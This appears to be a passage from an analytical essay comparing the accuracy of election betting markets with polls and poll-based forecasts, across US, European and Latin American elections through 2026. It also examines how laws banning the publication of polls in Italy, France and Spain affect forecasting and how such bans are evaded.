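| 1988 | 3.93 | 5.55 | 2.86 |
| 1992 | 5.68 | 7.06 | 4.21 |
| 1996 | 1.01 | 5.32 | 1.76 |
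| 2000 | 0.84 | 3.08 | 1.16 |
| 2004 | 0.89 | 1.52 | 0.79 |
| All | 2.41 | 4.46 | 2.13 |

The conversion more than halves the error of the polls and removes the market's advantage. It is less clear that converted polls are better than the market, because their lead of 0.28 points comes entirely from 1992. Without that year, both methods miss by about 1.6 points. Traders in 1992 may have trusted an economic model by Ray Fair, which had an excellent record and predicted 56% for George H. W. Bush, who lost. Erikson and Wlezien have stronger evidence from averaging a week of converted polls, which lowers the error to 1.7 points and beats the market in four of the five elections.

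Converting the polls also changes how long before the election the market does well. The next table shows how often the market price was closer to the result than that day's converted poll.

| Days before the vote | Days on which the market was closer |
|---|---|
| 181–210 | 17% |
| 151–180 | 32% |
| 121–150 | 27% |
| 91–120 | 64% |
| 61–90 | 44% |
| 31–60 | 49% |
| 0–30 | 64% |

Raw polls are least accurate early in a campaign, which is why the market seemed most impressive then. Compared with converted polls, the market did worst more than 120 days before the vote and did well in the last month.

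Prices also did not move before the polls did. When the market and the converted polls disagreed, the polls moved towards the market 50.1% of the time over the next week, about the rate expected by chance, and 46.3% of the time over two weeks.

The Iowa market's winner-take-all prices did even worse. Between 1992 and 2004, probabilities calculated from the polls were closer to the outcome on 87% of days. Traders overvalued long shots such as Bob Dole in 1996, and more than 90 days before the vote they kept prices near 50% even when the polls showed a clear leader. But cautious forecasts score worse than confident ones whenever the favourite wins, and four elections are too few to show that the traders were too cautious.

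Betting markets may have been more useful before opinion polls existed. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, compared bets on American presidential elections from before and after polls arrived, and found that prices predicted results far better in the period without polls. Many other things about elections and betting changed over the same decades, so this doesn't prove that traders did less of their own research once they had polls. It does show that a market can forecast well from other information.

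### The American midterms of 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 tested much larger markets. Traders bet more than $1.48 billion on that day's contests, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). They correctly expected Democrats to win both the House and the Senate, but missed some individual races, including a Democratic victory in South Carolina.

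Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times comparison of betting markets with election forecasts, which calculate odds from polls and other indicators. The Times found that markets did no better than the forecasts for most of the race but did better near the vote, "as forecasts and polling became stale". The test covered only individual races, starting 90 days before the vote.

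Traders did not need foresight to do better at the end, because they could read every published poll and forecast and adjust for what had happened since. A lot may have happened in a House district where the last pollster finished interviewing weeks earlier.

The pattern differs in other elections, and markets have not consistently been ahead at any distance from the vote. Sethi, in a comment on Gelman's post, says that in 2020 markets did better than *The Economist*'s model several months ahead but worse as the vote approached. Undark reports that in 2024 Sethi and other researchers compared Polymarket with three statistical models. Polymarket was not much better at predicting the presidential race, and it was particularly poor in races for Congress.

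FiftyPlusOne makes a much stronger claim for its poll-based model. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, reports that the model beat Kalshi on control of both chambers on all 95 days from 1 August to the vote. It also beat Polymarket on all 95 days for the Senate and on 93 for the House. In individual House races, the markets did slightly better for much of the summer.

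FiftyPlusOne graded its own forecasts here, and it sells them to campaigns and financial firms. It published the first one only on 3 August (Morris, 2026, *Democrats strongly favored to take the House, Senate tilts Democratic*), so nobody could have used the forecasts on the first two of the 95 days. There is some outside support from The New York Times, which ranked the model first over the whole campaign but behind the markets in the final days, as Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*.

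The larger problem is that all 95 daily comparisons depend on the result of one election, so they are not independent tests. On the last day, FiftyPlusOne gave the Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House and Kalshi gave them 94%. Because the Democrats won, the Brier scores (lower is better) are about 0.0004 and 0.0036. If they had lost, the scores would have been 0.96 and 0.88, and Kalshi would have scored better that day and on every other day when FiftyPlusOne was more confident of a Democratic win.

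After a landslide, the most confident forecast of the winner scores best. A January forecast that the Democrats were 100% certain to win the House would have scored better than every forecaster and market. Over many elections, a forecast of 98% scores better than one of 94% only if the true chance is above 96%, the midpoint between them, but one election can't show whether the true chance was 95% or 97%.

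Comparing forecasts across hundreds of separate races helps less than it seems to, because a national swing moves them all in the same direction. Gelman argues that a national election therefore provides only one data point for comparing forecasts. About a week before the 2022 midterms, prices on the exchange PredictIt implied a 72% chance that the Republicans would win the Senate, but they did not win it.

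Earlier prices better show how far ahead betting markets can predict a result. The markets identified the winner of the House months before the vote, with the Democrats' chance already at about 83% in July. They predicted the Senate poorly. Kalshi's traders gave the Republicans, who went on to lose it, a chance of more than 80% of keeping it in mid-2025 and 67% at the start of 2026, ten months before the vote, according to figures reported by Webull. From late May to the vote, the Democrats' chance of winning the Senate averaged 51% on Kalshi and 52% on Polymarket.

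### The Netherlands and Wisconsin

In the Dutch election of October 2025, the liberal party D66 won the most votes. Polymarket's traders had given it a 0.4% chance of this a month earlier and 8.5% the day before the vote, according to Atlatszo's *Better than polling?* (2026). The traders expected Geert Wilders's PVV to come first. Most pollsters also had the PVV ahead, but by the end of the campaign its lead was only one or two points, and D66 led in an Ipsos poll.

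The traders apparently treated a small lead in the polls as safe. Late polls miss a large party's share by 2.3 points on average, so an error of 4 points on the gap between two parties is not unusual. If 4 points is one standard deviation, a party that trails by 1.5 points finishes ahead roughly 35% of the time. Other parties also had some chance of coming first, which lowers the figure, but probably not to the 8.5% implied by the final price.

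In Iowa, traders made the opposite mistake and overvalued long shots. Marking down long shots to correct for that bias would have made the Dutch forecast worse.

Traders seem to have overreacted to a surprise in Romania's 2025 presidential election. After George Simion won the first round by a large margin, his price rose above 70%, although polls between the two rounds showed a tie. His opponent, Nicușor Dan, won the second round fairly comfortably.

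Polls and betting markets both favored the wrong candidate in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026. Polls had Francesca Hong far ahead, and Kalshi and Polymarket both put her chance of winning at about 95%, but David Crowley won by less than half a percentage point. In *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*, Grigera Naón (2026) quotes Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara's reply that "5% is not 0%".

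She is right, and a list of upsets proves little more. Grigera Naón mentions two other favourites that lost in 2026, each priced at about 75%, but journalists choose such cases after the result is known. The proper test is to take every contract that traded at 95% a fixed time before the vote and check whether about one in twenty lost.

Wisconsin is better evidence on the separate question of whether prices contain anything beyond the polls. Eddie Vale, a Democratic strategist who worked for Crowley, told NPR that traders are "just reacting belatedly to public information", Michigan Public reports. If so, a forecaster learns nothing from a market that agrees with the polls.

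Traders sometimes disagree with the polls and turn out to be right. In the Democratic primary for the Senate in Texas in March 2026, the polling average had Jasmine Crockett ahead of James Talarico for nearly the whole campaign. Lovinger (2026), in *Prediction Markets Picked Texas Democratic Primary Winner But Missed on GOP Race*, reports that traders put her chance below 40% within a week of her entering the race in December and kept it there for much of the campaign. Talarico won. Traders had picked him almost three months before the polls, which put him ahead only in the closing days. Markets may do better in primaries because informed traders can add more to polls of little-known candidates, but the Wisconsin race was also a primary.

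### Thin trading

Most election markets contain very little money, especially early on. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) examined 7,466 markets on that year's races for Congress, using data up to 10 August, twelve weeks before the vote. Traders had bet $133 million, but 95% of Kalshi's volume was in 50 of the 470 races. On Polymarket, 87% of the markets had attracted less than $10,000 each. In more than two thirds of these, a single $100 bet would have moved the price by five cents or more.

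A five-cent movement in such a market may mean that opinion has changed or that one person has placed a bet. The largest 1% of Polymarket accounts made 68% of the bets by value, and one person can own several accounts. Even a busy market can depend on one trader. Undark reports that in 2012 a single unknown person on the exchange Intrade made a third of all the bets on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million in two weeks. Kalshi says its large markets now withstand this kind of pressure, and that a bet of more than a million dollars on the Los Angeles mayoral primary moved the odds for only nine seconds.

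Thin trading matters most long before the vote, when a forecast would be most useful. By the same point in 2024, traders had placed only 8% of the money they eventually bet on that year's races for Congress. Traders have little reason to correct an early mistake, because the profit is small and slow to arrive. For example, a trader who is sure that a candidate will win can pay 95 cents for a contract in the spring and make a profit of five cents in November.

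However, a small market can still be accurate. In the last week of the 1996 campaign, traders in the Iowa vote-share market exchanged contracts worth just $312, yet the market's average error over the whole campaign was about one point. Those traders had many national polls to read, but House districts often have no polls, so a mistake in a thin market on a district race is much harder to notice.

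### Safe seats and claims of accuracy months ahead

Kalshi says that the favourites in its American election markets since 2024 have won about nine times out of ten, even based on prices three months before the vote, according to DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Turns Election Markets Into New Midterm Forecasting Hub*. Most American elections are not in doubt, so this record does not establish a lead time of 90 days.

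If 400 of the 470 seats are safe and 70 are competitive, a forecaster who names the obvious winner in every safe seat and tosses a coin for the rest will get 435 right on average, or 93%, without knowing anything about the competitive races. Always picking the incumbent did almost as well in the 2012 House races that Huberty examined.

Safe seats also improve the Brier score. If the same forecaster gives each obvious winner a 98% chance and each candidate in a competitive seat 50%, the average score is about 0.04. Kalshi reports a better score, 0.02, for prices just before a market closes, in a study of 2.3 million bets described in Semafor's *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*. But the study includes bets on inflation and other economic figures, and a price from the day of an election doesn't show how early a market can predict the result.

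Kalshi also says that outcomes priced at about 70% have happened about 70% of the time. This is more informative, because safe seats aren't priced near 70%. But a forecaster can pass this test without knowing anything about particular races. If incumbents win 90% of the time, a forecaster who gives every incumbent a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish a safe incumbent from one in trouble.

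To show that prices are accurate three months ahead, Kalshi could publish its results for only the races where the favourite was priced below, say, 80% at that point. It could then compare them with forecasts made from the polls available on the same day.

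## Bans on publishing polls and what fills the gap

During a poll blackout, when the law bans publishing new polls, outsiders can't compare an online signal with polls from the same day. In the Italian votes where the Semantic Brand Score (SBS) beat the last published polls, for example, the blackout covered the 15 days before the vote. A blackout makes a substitute for polls more valuable, but it also makes the substitute look more accurate, because the polls it is compared with are out of date.

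### How common bans are and how long they last

WAPOR, an association of public opinion researchers, and ESOMAR, which represents the market research industry, have surveyed laws on publishing election polls since the 1980s. In their latest survey, they found that 46% of 157 countries restrict publishing polls before an election (WAPOR and ESOMAR, 2023). Another 15% do not permit election polls at all, while 34% have election polls and let the media publish them up to the vote.

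Bans are most common in Latin America (79% of countries) and Europe (65%), according to *Threats to Opinion Polling Around the World* (Frankovic and Jodice, 2024). The median ban in Latin America lasts seven days, but half of the European countries with a ban restrict publication for only two or three days, as ESOMAR's *The Freedom to Conduct and Publish Opinion Polls* (2022) reports. Thirteen countries have bans of two weeks or more, and six of those bans last at least 30 days. Italy's ban is longer than about four fifths of the others.

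The table gives the results of all seven surveys from Frankovic and Jodice, whose figures for 2023 differ slightly from the published ones. The last column is the sum of the two before it.

| Survey | Countries | Ban on publishing | No election polls | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 45 | 20% | 7% | 27% |
| 1992 | 65 | 29% | 14% | 43% |
| 1996 | 78 | 27% | 12% | 39% |
| 2002 | 66 | 45% | 3% | 48% |
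| 2012 | 85 | 46% | 5% | 51% |
| 2017 | 133 | 55% | 5% | 60% |
| 2023 | 157 | 45% | 13% | 58% |

The share of countries where voters can't read a new poll just before the vote has hardly changed since 2017. The share with bans fell, which Frankovic and Jodice describe as "some improvement", but the share with no election polls rose by almost as much. The surveys also covered different countries, which makes any trend uncertain. Among countries in both of the last two surveys, little changed outside Latin America.

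The figures come from 200 experts, little more than one per country, rather than from a comparison of legal texts. An expert may misremember a law or describe one that nobody enforces. However, Research Live (2012) reports that government agencies or election offices enforced 87% of the 38 bans found that year.

### Reasons for bans and objections to them

The usual reason for a ban is that polls may change votes. In a 2019 order to the media (*Delibera n. 141/19/CONS*), AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, says the Italian ban protects undecided voters whom polls might unduly influence.

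Bianchi (2013) explains the legal basis in *Problematica costituzionale della diffusione dei sondaggi elettorali*. Italy's Constitutional Court has recognised a right to a genuine and equal electoral contest, and parliament may restrict the media to protect it. The main fear is a bandwagon effect, in which a party gains votes because it seems to be winning. Bianchi adds that there is no time to correct a false or slanted poll in the last days before a vote.

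Each of these arguments has a weakness. Even if polls change votes, voters may have good reasons to use them. Frankovic and Jodice point out that people in multi-party elections use polls to vote strategically, for example to avoid wasting a vote on a candidate who can't win. Polls also let voters check what politicians say about their own popularity. The danger of an uncorrected error applies to anything published on the eve of a vote, including a false claim about taxes.

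A ban also removes the polls that are usually the most accurate and leaves voters with older ones. This is a problem for critics who want stricter laws because they consider polls unreliable. A recent bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, includes the complaint that polls before the 2022 presidential election overestimated Valérie Pécresse by 3 points on average and underestimated Jean-Luc Mélenchon by 5. Errors of that size are a reason to check pollsters' methods, but not to ban only their final polls.

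Bianchi also doubts that a complete ban is reasonable, since much of the trouble comes from how politicians and the media use polls. He suggests that Italy's statistics office could certify polls before publication. Certification would deal with badly made polls but not with the bandwagon effect, since an accurate poll can also show who is winning.

Courts have disagreed about these arguments. In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), the Supreme Court of Canada struck down a ban on publishing polls in the last three days of a campaign. The majority held that the government could have required publishers to disclose a poll's methods instead of banning good and bad polls alike. In France, the highest administrative court upheld a one-week ban in 1999. In 2001, however, the Cour de cassation, the highest court for criminal cases, ruled that the same ban violated freedom of expression under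 the European Convention on Human Rights. Parliament shortened the ban in February 2002 to the day before the vote and election day.

### What each law counts as a poll

Italy bans the publication of polls from 15 days before a vote until voting ends. Bianchi describes a 1995 decree that extended the ban to 20 days and lapsed in the summer of 1996. The present ban, from a law of 2000, also covers polls carried out before the 15 days begin. Under AGCOM's *Regolamento in materia di pubblicazione e diffusione dei sondaggi* (2010), the media may not report a politician's remarks about a poll unless the poll was properly published before the ban.

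The ban explains why the polls for the 2016 run-off in Rome were so old. The run-off took place 14 days after the first round, and the ban covered the whole period between them, so nobody could legally publish a poll taken after the two candidates were known.

The 2010 regulation defines an opinion poll as a survey that puts a questionnaire to a sample of people. Search data, betting prices and counts of names in news articles involve no questionnaire. The regulation has a separate category for phone and website votes, where people choose to take part, but these also depend on asking questions.

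AGCOM has since widened the ban. For the 2018 general election, it extended the ban to these voluntary votes if they could influence the electorate. For the 2019 European election, it added *rilevazioni*, a broad word that can mean surveys or measurements. AGCOM (2026) used the same wording for that year's referendum on justice reform, and required online platforms to comply.

The word *rilevazioni*, read literally, could include a forecast based on news articles or tweets. If so, an Italian newspaper could not publish an SBS forecast one week before a vote, when the score is supposed to work best. But AGCOM's best-known decisions concern real polls, published openly or in disguise, so it is unclear whether the regulator would apply the ban to such forecasts. AGCOM (2023) told the government that the 2000 law needed revision, but the 15-day ban still applied to the referendum in March 2026.

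French law is narrower. For decades it did not define a poll, and the Commission des sondages, the polling regulator, used its own definition, which was a numerical measurement of a population's opinion using a representative sample. Parliament has amended the 1977 law twice, in 2002 and 2016 (Christine, 2024, *La Commission des sondages, gardien du temple des sondages électoraux en France*). The second amendment added the present definition, which is based on questioning a sample, so the ban does not cover social media forecasts like those of Filteris.

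The Commission des sondages argued against extending the law beyond polls in the strict sense, because it would have no criteria for checking anything else. This is a fair point about accuracy, since a regulator can compare a poll's sample with the census but has no equivalent standard for a million tweets. The regulator could still require companies to disclose which posts they counted and how.

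Spain's 1985 electoral law bans publishing polls in any medium during the five days before a vote. It also requires publishers to give details such as the sample size and margin of error, so it was clearly written for ordinary surveys. A forecast from news articles has no sample of voters and therefore no sampling margin of error.

None of these polling laws mentions betting prices, but governments can restrict them through gambling law. In *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), the French gambling regulator ANJ describes its blocking of Polymarket and repeats that prediction sites are illegal in France. Italy has also blocked the site. It became accessible again during a court case but was blocked again in 2026, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Polymarket blocked in Italia; website back on the Customs blacklist*. No Italian court has decided whether Polymarket is a betting company.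 These measures apply all year, so they are not meant to keep voters from seeing forecasts in the last days of a campaign.

### Private polls, disguised polls and polls from abroad

A ban on publishing polls does not stop parties from polling. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, explains that parties and candidates may still commission polls during the blackout, as long as they keep the results to themselves. Spain's law entitles parties to request the results of voting surveys that public bodies carry out during a campaign. When parties decide where to send money and volunteers, they can then use information that voters don't have.

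Some poll results leak during the bans. In Italy, websites have published them as reports on imaginary horse races. During the 2013 campaign, the polling site YouTrend described the election as a conclave, the meeting where cardinals choose a pope. Blitz Quotidiano easily identified the good-natured cardinal of Piacenza as Pier Luigi Bersani and the volcanic cardinal of Monza and Brianza as Silvio Berlusconi.

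In the same campaign, the pollster SWG offered its polls more openly, through a smartphone app. Blitz Quotidiano reports that AGCOM ruled this an "objective violation" of the ban, citing the uncontrolled spread of information.

In 2018, the regulator AGCOM warned that it would treat imaginary races as disguised polls, and pointed out that readers could not check whether the figures were reliable (*Il divieto di diffusione di sondaggi politico-elettorali vale per tutti i mezzi*, 2018). Five days later it announced that it had found numerous violations (*Provvedimenti per violazione del divieto di diffusione di sondaggi*, 2018).

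The news site Giornalettismo published an article about clandestine polls. It said that a colt called "Berlesque" had run a race in 36 seconds and was expected to win the most sacks of oats on 4 March, the date of the election. Giornalettismo replied that it was only reporting the news and had since removed the article. The regulator, AGCOM, found in its *Delibera n. 101/18/CONS* (2018) that the site had spread the result itself and had given a blog's figures more reach and credibility. Other websites had already copied the figures.

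The disguised poll was accurate if the colt stood for Berlusconi's coalition and its time in seconds stood for the coalition's percentage of the vote, since the coalition won 37%. Readers could not have known this in February, because anyone could have invented the time.

AGCOM ordered Giornalettismo to display a notice of the violation on its home page for 15 days. The order came six days before the vote and allowed two days to comply, so most of the 15 days fell after the election. The timing supports Bianchi's point that remedies come too late near a vote, and shows how hard a ban is to enforce.

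Polls published abroad are even harder to block. *El Periòdic d'Andorra*, a newspaper in neighbouring Andorra, has published polls on Spanish elections during Spain's five-day ban. Spanish readers can open its website, so the ban mainly affects people who don't know where to find these polls.

During Italy's 2022 general election, Razzante (2022), in *Sondaggi, quanta ipocrisia nel loro oscuramento*, asked whether pollsters really stop work during the blackout. The answer also matters for research on online signals. Suppose a private poll shows a party rising ten days before a vote. Party staff tell journalists, who write more about the party, and friends, who bet on it. The party's news mentions and betting price both rise, and they prove closer to the result than the last published polls. A researcher would probably conclude that journalists and bettors had detected the change without polls,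 although a pollster had found it first.

### Betting prices while people are voting

The same problem is worse on election day. In Portugal's presidential election of 18 January 2026, prices on Polymarket moved sharply before the results were public. *Portugal Blocks Polymarket Following Presidential Election Trading Surge* (Breen) cites the prices reported by the broadcaster Rádio Renascença.

| Candidate | Chance of becoming president, day before | Hours before the results | First-round vote |
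|---|---|---|---|
| António José Seguro | 75% | 95% | 31% |
| João Cotrim de Figueiredo | 16% | 2.5% | 16% |
| André Ventura | 5% | – | 23.5% |

Traders placed more than €4 million in late bets. Renascença raised the suspicion that some of them had inside information, though Breen reports no proof of a leak. An obvious possible source is exit polls, which broadcasters conduct as people leave polling stations and normally keep secret until voting ends.

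The price movements fit that explanation. Ventura reached the run-off and Cotrim de Figueiredo did not. Someone who knew this early would sell Cotrim de Figueiredo at 16% and buy Seguro, if they thought Ventura would be easier for Seguro to beat. The late prices left no more than 2.5% for Ventura and everyone else, so traders did not think reaching the run-off had improved his chances.

Portugal's gambling regulator, SRIJ, considers betting on politics illegal and ordered internet providers to block Polymarket. According to Breen, SRIJ told Polymarket two days before the election that it had 48 hours to withdraw from the country, so the warning came before the late bets and the jump in prices. The day after the vote, SRIJ said it was going ahead with the block, and Vodafone Portugal had blocked the site by 21 January. Kalshi, which had a much smaller market on the same election, remained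 accessible.

A market price based on an exit poll has no lead time before the vote, because the people polled have already voted. It may still appear hours before the official result and make the market's record look better. Cotrim de Figueiredo did not become president, so his price had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.026 the day before the vote and 0.0006 just before the results. In a study that used the last available price, this would count as an almost perfect forecast.

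To avoid this, researchers should use prices from before voting begins. In Portugal that means using the 75% price for Seguro rather than the later 95%. The later price could count as a forecast of the run-off, which was still three weeks away, but anyone who watched the news that evening could have made the same forecast.

Prices on Italy's referendum of 22 and 23 March 2026 also changed during voting. *It was the most social media driven referendum ever* (nss magazine, 2026) reports that Polymarket gave "Yes" a 67% chance in the first hours and did not favour "No" until the second day. "No" won with nearly 54%. About nine days before the vote, during the blackout, the prediction-market tracker PolyPulse had "No" ahead at 61.5% (*Italy Judicial Reform Referendum passes?*, 2026). Both sources are weak, and traders had bet only about $44,000 in the market that PolyPulse tracked. If the figures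 are right, the market was more accurate nine days before the vote (a Brier score of 0.15) than when voting began (0.45).

The old polls may have misled traders. In late February, Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) called it nearly certain that a higher turnout would help "Yes". It reported a YouTrend poll from 17 and 18 February that had "Yes" at 51.0% if turnout was 59.6%, and "No" at 51.5% if it was 48%. Actual turnout was about 59%, but "Yes" won only about 46% of the vote. Traders who saw a high turnout on the first day and remembered those polls would have bought "Yes".

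Italy's gambling authority blocked Polymarket in October 2025. By the time of the referendum, Italians could view the site again but officially could not place bets. They could therefore see Polymarket's 67% chance of "Yes" while newspapers could not publish polls.

### What a 15-day blackout costs in accuracy

The polling errors found by Jennings and Wlezien give a rough estimate of how much accuracy readers lose. Polls miss each party's share by about three points 50 days before a vote and by a little under two points on its eve. A straight line between the two gives

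cost of a ban ≈ 0.02 points × length in days

so a 15-day ban adds about 0.3 points to the average error. By the same rule, Spain's five days add 0.1 points and a 30-day ban adds 0.6.

These figures are probably too low, because polls improve faster near the vote. If half of the improvement comes in the last 15 days, Italy's ban adds 0.5 points to the error of the last published polls. The likely range of 0.3 to 0.5 points is between a sixth and a quarter of the polls' error on the last day.

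The effect on predicting the winner is also modest. Suppose a party leads by 3 points in the polls and errors on the lead have a standard deviation of 4 points. The party then has a 77% chance of finishing ahead. If the polls are 15 days older and the standard deviation rises by a fifth, to 4.8 points, the chance falls to 73%.

Late polls improve accuracy more in some campaigns than in others. In the four elections that Jennings and colleagues checked, the polling error for the two main parties was on average 0.9 points larger 12 to 18 days before the vote than on the last day. The difference was 0.2 points in Britain in 2015 but 1.5 points in France in 2017. France's present ban would have hidden almost none of the French improvement from voters, while a ban as long as Italy's would have hidden most of it.

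The estimate has other limits. Jennings and Wlezien averaged elections from many countries without separating those with bans from those without. Pollsters may also spend less on their final polls when nobody can publish them. The average error also doesn't measure everything that voters lose. If a party needs 3% of the vote to win seats, half a point may be the difference between 2.8% and 3.3%, which matters to a voter judging whether a small party will win any.

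A long ban also makes pollsters harder to judge. If the last published poll is more than two weeks old and wrong, its pollster can say that voters changed their minds afterwards. In the 2026 referendum, YouTrend's February poll missed by about 5 points at a turnout close to the actual one, but this doesn't show how much of the miss was polling error and how much was a late swing. Pollsters and parties could settle the question by releasing their private polls after the vote. With enough of these polls, researchers could measure directly how much predictive accuracy is lost during a blackout, instead of estimating it from other elections.

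### Whether a blackout improves news signals

Fronzetti Colladon suggested that Italy's ban might make the SBS more accurate. Journalists normally write many articles about who is ahead in the polls, which adds to the leading candidates' mentions. Without new polls, they may write more about issues and events, and the coverage may better reflect what voters care about. Nobody has tested this idea, and it isn't obviously true.

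Suppose that a proportion *w* of the coverage follows the polls and the rest depends on other things. For one party,

signal's error = w × polls' error + (1 − w) × error of other coverage

A complete blackout reduces *w*, the weight of polls in the signal, to zero. If *w* is 0.5 before the ban, and the polls overestimate a party by 2 points while other coverage overestimates it by 6, the signal is 4 points too high before the ban and 6 points too high during it, because the ban removes the more accurate part. With the two errors reversed, the signal's error would fall from 4 points to 2. A ban therefore improves the signal only if the other coverage is a better guide to the vote than the polls are, and the Italian results give little reason to expect that in most elections.

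A blackout could still make the news more useful in combination with polls. Suppose the polls have a typical error of 3 points and the news has one of 5, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average of the two has a typical error of 2.6, so the news helps. Now suppose the news follows the polls more closely and has a typical error of 4 points, but its errors have a correlation of 0.75 with those of the polls. The best weight for the news is then zero, so it adds nothing to the polls even though it is more accurate on its own than in the first case.

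The existing evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that the ban improves the SBS. The ban covers the last two weeks before an Italian vote, so the score should improve in both. In the three votes with weekly data, it improved from two weeks before the vote to one week before. But the ban can't explain why it became worse again in the final week, when journalists still had no new polls to report.

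The forecasts from German tweets in 2009 also became worse when they included the last eight days, although Germany bans only the publication of exit polls before voting ends. The cause in both countries may be last-minute campaigning. Before the 2026 referendum, for example, people posted listings on the second-hand clothing site Vinted urging a "No" vote, according to nss magazine. Counting such listings would have picked the right side, but they show what campaigners want rather than how most people will vote.

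A proper test would compare countries with and without bans. For each election, researchers would measure how much the error of the news signal changes between the week before the ban and the first week of it. They would then measure the change over the same weeks in countries without a ban. If the error falls from 6 points to 4 with a ban and from 6 to 4.5 without one, the estimated benefit is

(6 − 4) − (6 − 4.5) = 0.5 points

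The comparison is necessary because most forecasts improve as a vote approaches, whether or not there is a ban.

The researchers should also count the articles that mention polls each week. If journalists keep discussing old polls, leaked polls or betting prices, the blackout has not removed the influence it is meant to remove. This is quite likely, because polls published before the ban are exempt and polls in Italy have been disguised as horse races to get around the ban.

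Countries with long bans may also differ from others in the number of parties or the independence of the press. Comparing elections before and after a change in one country's law avoids some of these differences. France replaced a one-week ban with a much shorter one in 2002, so researchers could compare French news in the last week of campaigns before and after that year. But there are few national elections to compare, and newspapers changed a great deal over the same period.

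The test would need many elections. Suppose the change in the signal's error has a standard deviation of 3 points across elections. Researchers would then need about 35 elections with a ban and 35 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point benefit at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a 1-point benefit, they would need about 140 of each.
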